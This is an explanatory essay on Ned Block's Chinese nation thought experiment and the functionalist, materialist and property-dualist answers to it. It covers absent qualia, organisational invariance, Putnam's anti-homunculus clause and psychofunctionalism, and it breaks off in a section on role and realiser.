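# Functionalism, Materialism and Dualism as Answers to the Chinese Nation Argument

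## The Chinese nation argument and the choices it leaves

The Chinese nation argument is a thought experiment that the American philosopher Ned Block published in 1978 as an objection to functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, whatever they are made of. Block imagined the people of China using radios to carry out together the functions of one person's brain, and asked whether the whole system would feel anything. Many people's first answer is no. Functionalists seem bound to answer yes, and anyone who answers no needs another account of where feeling comes from. Some materialists say that feeling depends on the brain's physical makeup. Property dualists say that it is a nonphysical property, which physical systems have because of special laws of nature.

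### Experience and functional organisation

"Feeling" here means phenomenal consciousness, or experience for short. An organism has experience when there is "something it is like to be that organism", as Thomas Nagel (1974) puts it in *What is it like to be a bat?*. For example, there is something it is like to see a vivid green or to have a sharp pain. Philosophers call the felt qualities of such experiences qualia. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, separates experience from abilities that are also called consciousness, such as telling stimuli apart, reporting on them and controlling behaviour.

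Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a simple example in which pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to make a creature anxious, make it wince, and lead it to believe that its body is damaged and to want the state to end. In humans, the firing of certain nerve fibres might play this role, which would make it the realiser of pain in humans. A Martian with a silicon state that had the same causes and effects would be in pain too. This was functionalism's great attraction over the identity theory, which holds that pain is identical to a type of neural state, so that a creature without neurons could not have it. Block calls the fault of denying minds to things that have them chauvinism, and the fault of crediting minds to things that lack them liberalism. In his argument,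 he accuses functionalists of liberalism.

The pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs is its functional organisation. Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, illustrates it with a drinks machine that sells Coke for ten cents and has just two internal states, S1 and S2:

| Coin | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel (5 cents) | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
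| Dime (10 cents) | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

S2 is in effect the state of having five cents in credit. The table doesn't specify what S1 and S2 are. They could be two positions of a lever, two voltages or, Block adds, even something non-physical, so long as each leads to the right output and next state. A grid like this is a machine table. In the simplest form of functionalism, some vastly larger table describes every creature that has a mind, and each type of mental state is one of the states in the table. Nobody thinks a Coke machine wants anything, but as a crude picture of the idea, Block suggests calling S1 the desire for a dime and S2 the desire for a nickel.

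Two systems are functional duplicates when they have the same functional organisation and are in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers (1995) notes in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that without the second condition, a sleeping twin would count as his duplicate. Whether two systems match also depends on the grain of the description. A brain can be described as two interacting hemispheres or as billions of interacting neurons, and a system might match it on the coarse description but not on the fine one.

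Most functionalists have since moved from machine tables to a method that David Lewis took over from Frank Ramsey, which defines several mental states at once. Block's miniature version starts from a toy theory: skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the cry "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Next, strike out the mental words "pain" and "worry" and put variables in their place, keeping the words for inputs and outputs. Then say that states exist which fit the pattern:

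x is in pain if and only if there are two states, F₁ and F₂, such that skin damage causes F₁, F₁ causes both "ouch" and F₂, F₂ causes brow-wrinkling, and x is in F₁.

The definition is not circular, because no mental word remains on the right-hand side, but it is far too easy to satisfy. Block points out that a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" could satisfy it without feeling anything. Functionalists can agree, since the toy theory leaves out nearly everything we know about pain. Their bold hypothesis, as Block puts it, is that for some much richer psychological theory, the state the definition picks out is identical to pain. They disagree about whether common sense or scientific psychology should supply that theory.

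### From little men to a nation

Block objects that no functional theory, however rich, closes the gap between functional organisation and feeling. He describes a system that has the whole functional organisation of a person yet seems unlikely to have feelings.

Block begins with a robot that has a body like yours but a hollow head. The nerves from its sense organs connect to a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that drive its muscles. A crew of little men lives in the head, where a card on the wall shows a letter for the current state of the machine table that describes you. Each man is responsible for one square of the table. For example, when the card reads G and the light for input 17 comes on, one man presses the button for output 191 and changes the card to M. The job takes almost no intelligence, and no man needs to know what the others are doing.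 Together, however, they run your table, so the robot is your functional duplicate.

The nation case uses the same setup on a scale that Block thought more likely to be consistent with the laws of nature. Suppose that the government of China is converted to functionalism and agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. A billion citizens replace the little men. Each has a two-way radio that connects them to other citizens and to an artificial body like the robot's, and satellites display the letter for the current state where the whole country can see it. The citizens and satellites together serve as the body's brain. Block does not mind that this brain is outside the body, since he sees nothing absurd in a person whose own brain controls the body by radio.

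Later retellings often change the set-up. In *The Chinese Room Argument*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the citizens telephone one another from call lists, and each call stands for one neuron triggering another. According to the encyclopedia's account of functionalism, Block picks China because its population is about the number of neurons in a brain. Block's own reason was that China had a billion inhabitants. A brain has something like a hundred times as many neurons. His citizens stand in for squares of a table that describes the states of the whole person, and the squares do not correspond to parts of the brain.

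The idea of building a mind or a computer out of people predates the Chinese nation argument. In Dneprov's *The Game* (1961), 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium translate a Portuguese sentence without knowing they are doing so. In a 1974 colloquium at MIT, Lawrence Davis described a robot whose pain system consisted of telephone lines and offices full of staff.

One worry is that the nation could not duplicate a person in only an hour, since a person's organisation includes how they would react to a week of dull reading. Block answers that a machine table is a set of conditionals about what the system would do, given any state and any input. A system satisfies these conditionals at a moment if they are true of it then, whether or not it ever receives the inputs. For example, a pocket calculator that is about to be destroyed can still add numbers that nobody will ever type into it.

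Another worry is that a flood on the Yangtze could wreck the performance, though it would not do the same to you. Block replies that whoever describes a system also says where its boundary lies. In his description, only signals in the artificial body's nerves count as inputs, so a flood is a malfunction, like a bomb in a computer.

The system would also be extremely slow. Block doubts that speed matters, because we can imagine meeting intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only through time-lapse film. If it does matter, he appeals to a nation that could have worked at normal speed under different laws of nature: "Metaphysical possibility is all my argument requires."

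### What follows if the nation feels nothing

Block concludes only that there is a "prima facie doubt" about whether the nation has any mental states at all, and especially about whether there is anything it is like to be the nation. The citizens have experiences of their own, such as boredom, but the doubt is about the system as a whole, a separate subject that should have a headache whenever the person it duplicates would have one.

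Block calls this reasoning the Absent Qualia Argument. Suppose an experience Q, such as a particular pain, is identical to a machine-table state S. Then the nation must have Q whenever it is in S. But if there is nothing it is like to be the nation, it lacks Q even when it is in S, so Q is not S. Block claims only that it is doubtful whether the nation has experiences, so his argument only casts doubt on the identity.

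Block needs a rule about the burden of proof to turn the doubt into a reason for rejecting functionalism. His rule is that one should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence unless there is an independent reason to believe the consequence, a way to explain the absurdity away, or a good reason to believe the doctrine. The rule is sensible but weaker than a refutation, because a functionalist can escape it by supplying any one of these, such as an independent reason to think that the nation would feel. Block argues that functionalists who rely on common-sense psychology have supplied none of them. He also defends the judgement about the nation against the complaint that a brain looks like an equally unlikely seat of experience.

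Block is less critical of functionalists who rely on scientific psychology. Any true psychological theory about you would also be true of a system that fully copied your psychology, and he accepts this as a reason to credit the system with beliefs, memories and whatever else psychology explains. But he doubts that psychology explains qualia. The Chinese nation argument is therefore much stronger as an argument about experience than as an argument about thought.

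The dispute comes down to three claims that cannot all be true:

- Functional duplicates share experience.
- The Chinese nation could be a functional duplicate of a conscious person.
- The Chinese nation would feel nothing.

If the Chinese nation functionally duplicated a person in pain, and functional duplicates share experience, the nation would be in pain. So three claims cannot all be true: that functional duplicates share experience, that the nation could be such a duplicate, and that it would feel nothing. Logic alone does not settle which to drop. A functionalist can accept that the nation would feel pain, or narrow the theory so that the nation no longer qualifies as a duplicate. Someone who is sure that the nation would feel nothing, and who grants that it could be a duplicate, has to deny that functional duplicates share experience. They then have to explain what fixes experience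 if organisation does not.

### Two questions about the tie between brain and experience

Someone who gives up functionalism need not become a dualist, and can still be a materialist. Materialism is the view that the physical facts necessitate all the facts, so physical duplicates, systems alike in every physical respect, must share experience. Property dualists hold that experiences are non-physical properties of physical systems, and they need not believe in souls. They think a psychophysical law connects brain and experience, and that this law of nature could have been otherwise. Chalmers illustrates the difference with an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If dualism is true, God still had work to do after creating all the physical processes in our world to make sure that it contained consciousness, whereas if materialism is true, creating those processes was enough.

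Neither definition settles whether the nation has experience, because the nation consists of citizens, radios and satellites and is not a physical duplicate of any person. A materialist can therefore say that it lacks experience because it lacks some physical feature of brains. Block leaned towards this view, and thought it reasonable to suppose, tentatively, that the physiological or physico-chemical nature of our information processing determines qualia. Functionalists are usually materialists too. If every realiser is physical, physical duplicates must have the same organisation and so, on the functionalist view, the same experience. Functionalism does not strictly require physical realisers, since a soul could in principle play the causal role of pain.

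Chalmers separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is which features of a physical system its experience depends on. The main candidates are its functional organisation and the physical make-up of the realisers. The second is whether this dependence holds with metaphysical necessity, so that things could not have been otherwise, or by contingent law, as gravity does. Because an answer to one question leaves the other open, there are four positions.

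| | The tie holds with necessity | The tie holds by contingent law |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisation fixes experience** | Functionalism: a nation that duplicates a person must feel what the person feels | Chalmers's dualism: such a nation feels what the person feels under our laws, but might not under others |
| **Physical make-up of the realisers fixes experience** | Realiser-based materialism, including the identity theory: the nation feels nothing if it lacks the physical property that experience consists in | Realiser-based dualism: the nation feels nothing if it lacks the physical property that the laws link to experience |

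Deciding whether the Chinese nation would have experiences does not by itself settle the choice between materialism and dualism. Chalmers, a dualist, agrees with the functionalist that the nation would have them, while the identity theorist, a materialist, can agree with the realiser-based dualist that it would not.

Chalmers calls the principle behind his position organisational invariance. It holds that in our world any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious being, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. All the positions in the top row share this principle. Chalmers says in his 1995 paper that it is compatible with some forms of physicalism as well as with property dualism, and he argues for dualism separately.

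### Which kind of possibility the argument needs

The columns also matter for how much the thought experiment can prove. A situation is naturally possible if the actual laws of nature allow it, and metaphysically possible if it could have been the case under some laws, actual or not. On the usual view, gravity that weakened with the cube of distance is metaphysically possible, though our laws exclude it.

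If pain is identical to a certain functional state, as a functionalist might claim, then neither can occur without the other, whatever the laws of nature. Likewise, if water is H₂O, no possible situation contains H₂O without water. A single metaphysically possible case in which the functional state occurs without pain would therefore refute the identity. The case need not be one that could occur in our universe, so Block need not worry about how slowly his nation would operate.

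Organisational invariance is a claim about what happens under our laws of nature, so a counterexample would have to be a nation that could duplicate a person under those laws and still lack experience. A nation without experience in a world with different laws is no evidence against the principle. Chalmers compares this to relativity, since being able to make sense of a world without relativity doesn't show that Einstein was wrong. A dualist like Chalmers can therefore grant that there could have been a nation that duplicated a person and felt nothing, but deny that any such nation could exist in our world.

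Block guesses that a billion people may be enough, with one person to each square of the machine table, but a table with a billion squares can distinguish at most a billion states. Thirty on-off switches have more joint settings than that (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Unless an adequate table for a human being can ignore nearly all the differences between brain states, no nation would have enough people to run it. This does not harm the argument against an identity claim, which needs only a remote possibility. To count against organisational invariance, however, the nation would have to copy the brain part by part, with each citizen doing the work of a hundred or so neurons. That is closer to the version in the retellings, and it is the version Chalmers has in mind, since he works at the level of neurons. But Block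 concedes in a note that when billions of little men each simulate a single neuron, the intuition that the system has no mind "seems to founder".

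## Functionalism: accept that the nation is conscious, or narrow the theory

Functionalists can accept that the nation feels or narrow the theory to exclude it, but both options have drawbacks. Whether functionalism is worth keeping despite them depends on how much it explains.

### The case for functionalism

Functionalism grew out of the failure of behaviourism, the view that a mental state is just a tendency to behave in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Gene, who may believe that it is going to rain and still leave his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. Gene's behaviour depends on his desires as well as this belief, so the belief has no characteristic behaviour of its own. Functionalists therefore defined each mental state partly by its relations to other mental states. This definition fits the way we ordinarily explain what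 people do, and it fits cognitive psychology, where researchers explain behaviour through interacting internal states.

Functionalism also allows for many kinds of minds. Block, though an opponent of functionalism, explains why this counts against the identity theory. The fact that different materials can realise the same machine table does not refute the identity theory by itself. Wooden, metal and glass objects can have the same temperature, and temperature is still a physical property, because their molecules have the same average kinetic energy. It is hard to think of anything that could play the part of kinetic energy for machine tables. When a Coke machine has five cents in credit, one model might have a lever in a certain position and another a certain voltage in a circuit. No interesting physical property seems common to these two states and to every other way of building the machine.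 If pain is similar, the identity theory is chauvinist.

Functionalists can allow this variety and remain materialists. The usual argument goes back to Lewis's 1966 paper. Pain is whatever state has certain causes and effects, and almost certainly only physical states have them. So a creature's pain is very probably a physical state, though it may be a different one in different creatures. On this account, nobody needs a special law of nature to connect pain with the nerve activity that realises it, just as nobody needs one to connect the heart with the organ that pumps the blood.

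The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, goes further and treats functionalism as the normal assumption of science. A cannonball's path depends on its mass and density, whether it is made of iron or gold. A heart could be made of anything that pumped the blood without damaging it. Neuroscientists have often found that some detail of brain chemistry matters after all. Dennett thinks this supports functionalism, though others have taken it as evidence against the theory, because each chemical turned out to matter for what it does. The finding makes the Chinese nation harder to organise, since its citizens would have to reproduce the effects of the chemicals as well as the firing of the neurons.

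Block thought that functionalism was more popular than the arguments for it justified. Putnam had argued in 1967 that it was a better hypothesis than behaviourism or materialism. Block replied that the best available explanation deserves belief only if it is at least minimally adequate, and that the mind-body problem may have no solution of the kind these theories offer. He also attacked the idea that scientists tell us what things are by describing their relations to other things. If you replace the word "proton" with a variable in current physical theory, antiprotons fit the description just as well as protons do, yet the two annihilate each other on contact. A functionalist can say that only mental states consist in their causal relations, but can then no longer appeal to general scientific practice.

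These are good objections to the view that functionalism is proven. They are weaker against the claim that functionalism is merely less problematic than its rivals, because Block himself is inclined to think that every proposed solution to the mind-body problem, dualism included, has fatal difficulties.

### Accepting that the nation feels

The simplest response is to agree that the nation would be conscious and explain why this sounds wrong. Dennett's account of consciousness leads in this direction. He builds on the global neuronal workspace model of the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache. On this model, many specialised networks in the brain process information unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when attention amplifies it into coordinated activity across the brain, which makes it available for memory, evaluation and deliberate action.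 Dennett insists that this availability is consciousness itself, rather than a cause of it.

He compares it to fame. A novelist is about to become famous, with a magazine cover at the printer's and a television appearance arranged, when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and nobody pays attention to anything else for a month. Everything that normally leads to fame is in place, but the novelist does not become famous, because fame consists in what happens afterwards.

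Dennett does not discuss the Chinese nation in this paper, but his view applies to it fairly directly. If the citizens reproduce a person's whole functional organisation, then some of the information that passes between them will win the same competition for influence and have the same effects on the rest of the system. In Dennett's view, consciousness requires nothing more. It does not matter that no citizen knows about the nation's headache, since no cell in your body knows about yours. Dennett describes the brain as hordes of little agents. He avoids an endless series of minds within minds by requiring each agent to be stupider than the whole it belongs to, until machines could replace the simplest ones. Block's citizens may be clever, but each citizen's job takes almost no intelligence.

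Block counts a system as having a functional organisation at an instant if the right conditionals are true of it then. Dennett's view adds the condition that consciousness must have its usual effects. He thinks being conscious for a few milliseconds without them makes no more sense than being famous for a few minutes without the usual effects of fame. On his view, a nation that was ready to run but not yet running would have no experiences.

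Many people will object that this leaves out how a headache feels. Dennett replies that "qualia" can mean two things. If the word covers all the subtle reactions that no finite list will capture, such as the slight relaxation that a childhood smell brings on, then qualia exist, but they are more functional properties. If it means something in an experience independent of all causes and effects, then no functional account will capture qualia, and we have no reason to believe in them.

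Here Dennett imagines Americans who accept that francs and yen are worth only what they will buy, but who feel that a dollar also has a value of its own, which he calls its *vis*. No economist will ever explain vis, but that is not a failure of economics. Block had responded to an earlier version of this view, on which consciousness contains only judgements, by complaining that Dennett "destroys qualia in order to save them".

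The comparison with dollars works only if our evidence for qualia is as poor as the evidence for vis. An opponent can answer that vis is a guess about banknotes, whereas pain is something we feel. Dennett would answer that a scientist's data are people's beliefs and reports about their experiences, and that whether the beliefs are true is a further question. They disagree about whether a theory must explain experience itself or only our conviction that we have it. Experiments on the nation would not settle this, because it would report a headache whether or not it felt one.

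The British philosopher Keith Frankish has defended Dennett's side of this disagreement under the name illusionism. According to Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary that Frankish checked in September 2025, conscious experiences are real but lack the irreducibly subjective qualities they seem to have. Those qualities are like impossible objects, which can be drawn but cannot exist. Experiences actually have functional properties that the brain misrepresents to itself. Frankish argues that when a property resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.

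Illusionism blocks the Absent Qualia Argument at its first step by denying that you have any conscious quality that the nation would lack. According to an illusionist, the nation would have all the functional properties of your headache and would be under the same illusion about them, so it would be conscious in the only sense in which anyone is. Illusionism is hard to accept, however, especially for pain, because an illusion of agony seems to be agonising itself. To meet this objection, an illusionist has to describe how the brain represents its own states without including any feeling in the description.

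Functionalists who find that hard to accept can instead explain why experience is hard to detect from outside. The American philosopher William Lycan did this in his 1987 book *Consciousness*, in reply to Nagel's argument about bats. He argued that seeing a brain that is sensing red is nothing like sensing red, but that a materialist should expect this, because observing a state represents it differently from being in it. Closer To Truth's *Lycan's Homuncular Functionalism* describes his later argument that we cannot put what an experience is like into words, and that we cannot explain what we cannot express. So someone who inspects the citizens and their radios will not find a headache, just as a surgeon who inspects your neurons will not find one.

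David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson make a similar point in a textbook chapter, *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. They imagine a very intelligent being the size of a microbe travelling through a human brain. It would see widely spaced objects sending simple signals back and forth, and might conclude that there was no intelligence there. They suggest that we make the same mistake about the nation, which is too big for us to see as one thing. Their chapter is about belief, desire and intelligence, and they treat feeling separately. The story shows that looking at the parts is a poor test for a mind, but it leaves open whether the nation has a mind that feels.

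Accepting that the nation has experience is the most principled functionalist response, because it leaves the theory unchanged. To answer Block, though, functionalists still need an independent reason to believe that the nation feels. Chalmers offers one in his arguments about replacing neurons one at a time. Functionalists may also have to attribute experience to other unlikely things, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that materialists in general should expect the United States to be conscious already.

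### Denying that a nation could do it

The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland attacked the thought experiment instead, in a 1981 paper. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan 1987) reports their calculation that a table adequate to the human mind would need at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi. Counting joint settings, as with the on-off switches, soon leads to a number of this size. A human retina has roughly a hundred million light-sensitive cells. If each is either on or off, they have 2^100,000,000 joint settings, or about 10^30,000,000, and a table that treated each setting as a different input would need that many rows. The Churchlands argue that nobody can picture such a population, so when we judge that the nation would feel nothing, we are picturing something far too small to duplicate a person.

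Sayan replies that the Churchlands wrongly assume that every possible combination of input and state needs its own homunculus. For example, a table of the sums of all pairs of eight-digit numbers has 10^16 entries, but a child who adds one column at a time needs only 200 facts, the sums of the hundred pairs of digits with and without a carried one. A team using the child's method would give every answer in the table, although no member stood for an entry in it. Sayan argues that the human mind, too, can be simulated without such an enormous number of homunculi, which restores some force to Block's example.

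The most natural way to economize is to have each citizen act as one neuron, as in the retellings with telephones. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, who use such a version, admit that China has too few people, that the process would be far too slow and that the citizens would get bored and careless. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and China has about 1.4 billion people, so each citizen would have to act as about 61 neurons.

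The nation would run far more slowly than a brain. Suppose that each neuron receives signals from seven thousand others, and that each of these fires once a second. A citizen then has about 430,000 signals to process for every second of brain activity, which at one signal per second takes five days without sleep. The hour in Block's story would cover less than a hundredth of a second of brain activity, which Dennett considers too short for anything to become conscious. The nation would need about ten months of uninterrupted work to reproduce one minute of that activity.

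Block has already answered the point about speed with his creatures whom we can understand only through time-lapse films, and who can understand us only by slowing our films down. He says that treating the time scale as all-important "seems crudely behavioristic". The size of the population is no defence of the claim that pain is a functional state either, because the argument requires only that the nation be metaphysically possible. The Churchlands' reply leaves functionalism unchanged, and functionalists still have to say what would be true of the nation if it could do the job.

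It does weaken Block's evidence, though. The version with one person for each square of the table gives the clearest impression of mindlessness, but it would need more people than we can imagine. The version with one person for each neuron is much easier to imagine, but Block finds that the intuition breaks down there. His explanation is that such a system would have psychological mechanisms like yours, and would differ from you neurologically except on a very abstract description.

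### Barring minds made of minds

Putnam anticipated the problem in his 1967 paper proposing that pain is a functional state. He added the condition that nothing able to feel pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation required for feeling pain, so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single subject of pain.

Block considers three readings of the clause. If it excludes only systems whose parts all have minds, it does not exclude his robot, whose artificial body is a part without a mind. If it excludes any system with a minded part, it implies that pregnant women cannot feel pain. The best version excludes only systems whose minded parts play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

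Against this version, Block imagines a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and there are intelligent people much smaller than our elementary particles. They build spaceships the size of our electrons and protons and fly them so as to copy the behaviour of these particles, producing large quantities of "oxygen" and "carbon" that behave just as ours do. You settle there without knowing this, breathe the air and eat what you grow. Since bodies constantly exchange molecules with their surroundings, after a few years you consist mainly of tiny people in spaceships. Block thinks you would still feel pain, since your synapses would work as before and, as far as anyone knows, nothing below that level affects the mind. But Putnam's clause would exclude you, because your organisation would now depend on parts that have minds.

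Block varies the case to see whether some detail explains his judgement. The little people might intend to simulate your functional organisation, or your spouse might have consisted of such matter since birth. Neither change affects his judgement much. He thinks the case differs from the Chinese nation because the particle people alter your microphysics but leave your psychology and neurophysiology alone, whereas the people of China replace both.

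The human brain is a problem for Putnam's clause too. Surgeons have sometimes treated epilepsy by cutting the nerves that join the two hemispheres. Observations of these patients suggest to Block that each hemisphere has the organisation of a sentient being, and people can remain sentient after losing one hemisphere. If so, the clause implies that nobody with both hemispheres can feel pain. Block even suggests that a single neuron might turn out to have the same functional organisation as some species of insect. If X-rays revealed thousands of trained fleas in your skull, each in charge of one square of your machine table, Block could not decide whether you would still know that you had feelings, but a supporter of the clause would have to conclude that you had never been in pain.

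A functionalist could reword the clause again so that the particle people count as conscious and the nation does not, but Block is right that this would be ad hoc. Nothing in functionalism explains why it should matter whether a part has a mind, as long as the part does its job. The clause also allows two systems with the same organisation to differ in experience because their parts are different kinds of thing, which functionalists had set out to deny.

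### From common sense to scientific psychology

A more promising way to narrow the theory is to change the psychology that defines the functional roles. Some functionalists, including Lewis, rely on platitudes about the mind that everybody knows. Block argues that these platitudes are not detailed enough. Wine drinkers immediately recognise the taste of tannin, but few people know anything about its typical causes and effects, so a definition based on common knowledge could not distinguish it from another equally obscure taste. Platitudes can also be false. Lewis suggests requiring only that most of them be true, but this makes similar sensations even harder to distinguish.

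Psychofunctionalists such as Jerry Fodor identify pain with the state that has the role of pain in a true scientific psychology, which may involve unconscious processes that are not part of common sense. They can also let scientists decide where a mind's inputs and outputs begin. Suppose a clinic removes a patient's brain for cleaning and keeps it connected to the body by radio, and an accident then destroys the body. The brain no longer produces any of the behaviour mentioned in common-sense platitudes about the mind, though it may think and feel much as before. A psychofunctionalist can still count it as having a mind by treating nerve impulses as its inputs and outputs.

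Psychofunctionalism helps with the original Chinese nation. Its citizens look up a letter, check for a signal and change the letter, which may be nothing like what goes on in a person. If human psychology involves searching memory stores and comparing items, the nation is not a psychofunctional duplicate of a person, because it does neither, and the theory does not imply that it feels anything. The exclusion is principled, because the reason for trusting scientists about the nature of mental states has nothing to do with nations, and the theory is still a form of functionalism.

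But the organisers could try again, with one citizen fetching items from a list, another comparing them with stored ones, and so on until every true psychological theory about you was also true of the nation. Block credits such a system with beliefs and memories but doubts that it feels anything. In support, he points out that psychologists who study sensation measure how people's judgements vary with the stimulus. A nation that felt nothing would give the same results, so qualia may lie outside psychology.

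The philosopher Ian Phillips points out a gap in this argument in his review of *Blockheads!*, a 2019 collection of essays on Block's work. No physiology we can now conceive of explains qualia either. Block can reply that we know we have brains and qualia, but it is just as true that we are information-processing systems with qualia. Phillips suggests that, other things being equal, we should prefer the boldest and most general theory that fits the data, which would favor psychofunctionalism. He shows that Block needs a separate reason to restrict qualia to biological creatures, though he doesn't establish that the second nation feels.

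### Liberalism or chauvinism

Psychofunctionalists exclude the first nation by demanding more similarity to human beings, and Block thinks they demand too much. He imagines that we meet Martians who behave roughly as we do. We trade with them, watch each other's films and read each other's philosophy journals. Martian and human psychologists then discover that the two species work very differently inside. One might be born with abilities that the other has to learn, or store many answers that the other calculates. If mental states are the states of human psychology, then the Martians have none, even though they behave roughly as we do. Block calls this crude human chauvinism.

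Psychofunctionalists could look for a universal psychology that covers every creature with a mind. But they would have to decide which creatures to include before they had the theory. Block allows that they might start from intuition and refine the list as they went, as biologists and linguists have done. This would remove the problem if it worked, but he sees no way of knowing whether it would.

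He thinks that a deeper difficulty lies in the inputs and outputs. Functionalists define internal states by their relations to these, so they need some independent way of saying what inputs and outputs are. Block finds fault with every way he can think of:

| How to describe inputs and outputs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Light and sound reaching the sense organs, and movements of arms and legs | Chauvinism: excludes minds in snake-like bodies, or creatures that communicate by magnetic fields |
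| Nerve impulses | Chauvinism: excludes machines and any creature without neurons |
| Simply as input 1, input 2, output 1 and so on | Liberalism: includes the economy of Bolivia |
| Actions, such as punching someone who has offended you | Uses mental terms, which functionalists set out to do without |

In the Bolivian case, a rich sheik gains control of the country's economy. He picks some financial quantities as inputs, others as outputs and others as internal states. He can pick any quantity, however strange, such as the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. He then rigs the financial system so that these quantities affect one another just as his own mental states do. If inputs and outputs can be anything, functionalism implies that the economy has a mind like his. Block regards it as a fixed point of the debate that the economy has no such mind.

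Block also argues more generally that no physical description of outputs will do. Imagine that a fire has burned you so badly that you communicate best through your brain waves. An exciting thought produces a pattern that your listeners read as a dot in Morse code, and a dull thought produces a dash. Your brain is now part of your output equipment. Functionalists hold that no single physical description fits the internal states of all and only the creatures with minds. If internal states can serve as outputs, then no physical description will fit all and only those creatures' outputs either. Functionalists therefore face the objection that they raised against the identity theory. Block presents this as an argument about the burden of proof and does not claim that it is conclusive.

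Functionalists have at least a partial answer. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson require the right kind of connection between a system's states and the things in its environment that those states are about. Without the robot, the citizens of China would be exchanging signals that had no natural connection to anything, and the same seems true of the sheik's financial quantities. The requirement is principled, since functionalists have reason to want beliefs about rain to be connected to rain, whether or not they are trying to exclude the Bolivian economy. It is also consistent with functionalism, because the connections are causal. But it does not exclude Block's original nation, which has an artificial body with sense organs. It is also not obvious which connections are of the right kind, given that the burned patient's are so unusual.

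Block's charge of liberalism also rests on the judgement that neither Bolivia nor the nation has a mind. A functionalist who already accepts that the nation feels could accept that Bolivia does too, on the ground that the sheik really has built a system with the causal organisation of a person. The charge of chauvinism is harder to dismiss this way, since functionalists themselves used it against the identity theory.

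### Requiring a purpose or a mechanism

Lycan narrows the theory by adding purpose, a view often called teleological functionalism. He sees a person as a hierarchy of systems, from whole faculties down to cells, in which each component has a job in the larger system that contains it. What counts as a function at one level is structure for the level above. On this view, a system is in pain only if its states have the right pattern of causes and effects and belong to components whose job is to produce that pattern. Asked about it later for the blog post *Teleofunctionalism Uber Alles?*, Lycan said he was still happy with his 1987 account.

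Requiring mental states to have a purpose rules out accidental duplicates, such as a cloud of gas whose molecules briefly moved in the pattern of someone's thoughts. Whether it rules out the nation depends on where purposes come from. If they can come from design, the nation has them, because the officials of China gave every citizen a job in order to realise a mind. If they can come only from a history of natural selection, the nation doesn't meet the requirement, but neither would a cell-for-cell copy of you made this morning. On this view, the copy would have your brain and behave as you would, but feel nothing because it lacked that history.

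Some philosophers allow that a system's history helps determine whether it is conscious. Michael Tye, in his contribution to *Blockheads!*, judges that the nation lacks experience, but that a person made of Block's particle people has it, as does a person whose neurons have been replaced one by one with silicon chips. He concludes that a system's history matters as well as its functions. Phillips objects that Tye leaves it unclear whether his nation copies human psychology in detail. If it does not, psychofunctionalism would explain all three judgements without appealing to history.

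Lycan's condition is principled, because biologists already need purposes to distinguish what a heart is for from what it merely does, such as making a noise. He also holds that descriptions can involve purpose to different degrees, so he need not draw a sharp line between minds and mere mechanisms. His view is still functionalist in the broad sense, but it drops the claim that only present causal organisation counts.

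The other proposal requires a particular kind of mechanism. The online essay *China brain* recommends it as the main option that Block's argument leaves functionalists, and credits it to Gualtiero Piccinini's book *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020). On this account, a mental state's role belongs to the concrete brain mechanism that performs it, and the abstract pattern of the computation is not enough. A nation that passes radio messages might follow the pattern without containing such a mechanism.

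A thousand people could exchange messages that tracked every change of pressure in a beating heart, and no blood would move. If experience depends on some physical effect in the way that circulation depends on pumping, a nation of people exchanging messages might not produce that effect. We know that a heart has to pump blood, but nobody has identified the corresponding effect for experience. Until someone does, excluding the nation on this ground is ad hoc, because the functionalist assumes that the effect exists in order to exclude the nation. The exclusion could become principled if neuroscientists found such an effect and could explain why experience depends on it.

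Whether the result is still functionalism depends on how the mechanism is defined. If it is defined by what its parts do, then anything that does the same will serve, and the proposal is functionalism with a more detailed list of roles. Defining it by what the parts are, whatever they do, abandons functionalism. Block has clearly moved towards the second option. *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) reports that in a recent paper he criticises "meat neutral" theories for neglecting the possibility that consciousness needs the biological processes that underlie the brain's computations. Anyone who takes that view can say that the nation feels nothing, but must explain why biology should matter to experience when something else could play the same role.

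## Materialism without functionalism

Someone can deny that the Chinese nation feels anything and still hold that the physical facts determine all the others, because a billion people with radios differ physically from a brain in almost every way. Block leaned towards this position in *Troubles with Functionalism*, where he tentatively tied qualia to the physical and chemical nature of our information processing, but he did not say which property mattered. Philosophers and neuroscientists have since proposed several, which lead to different conclusions about whether other unusual systems feel anything.

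### Role and realiser

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (online 2025, print 2026), Block explains the idea using fragility. A fragile thing breaks when hit with a hammer. That disposition is the role, and the realiser is whatever makes the thing break. In glass, the realiser is the disorderly arrangement of the molecules, and in cast iron it is a mass of tiny cracks. A glass and an iron pan need not share anything besides their fragility.

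Functionalists think that pain is like fragility, so anything with a state that has the right causes and effects is in pain. A materialist who rejects functionalism thinks that pain is more like the disordered structure that makes glass fragile. That structure is a physical condition in its own right, and cast iron is fragile without it. On this view, pain's causes and effects help us identify it in human beings, but it hurts because of its physical nature.

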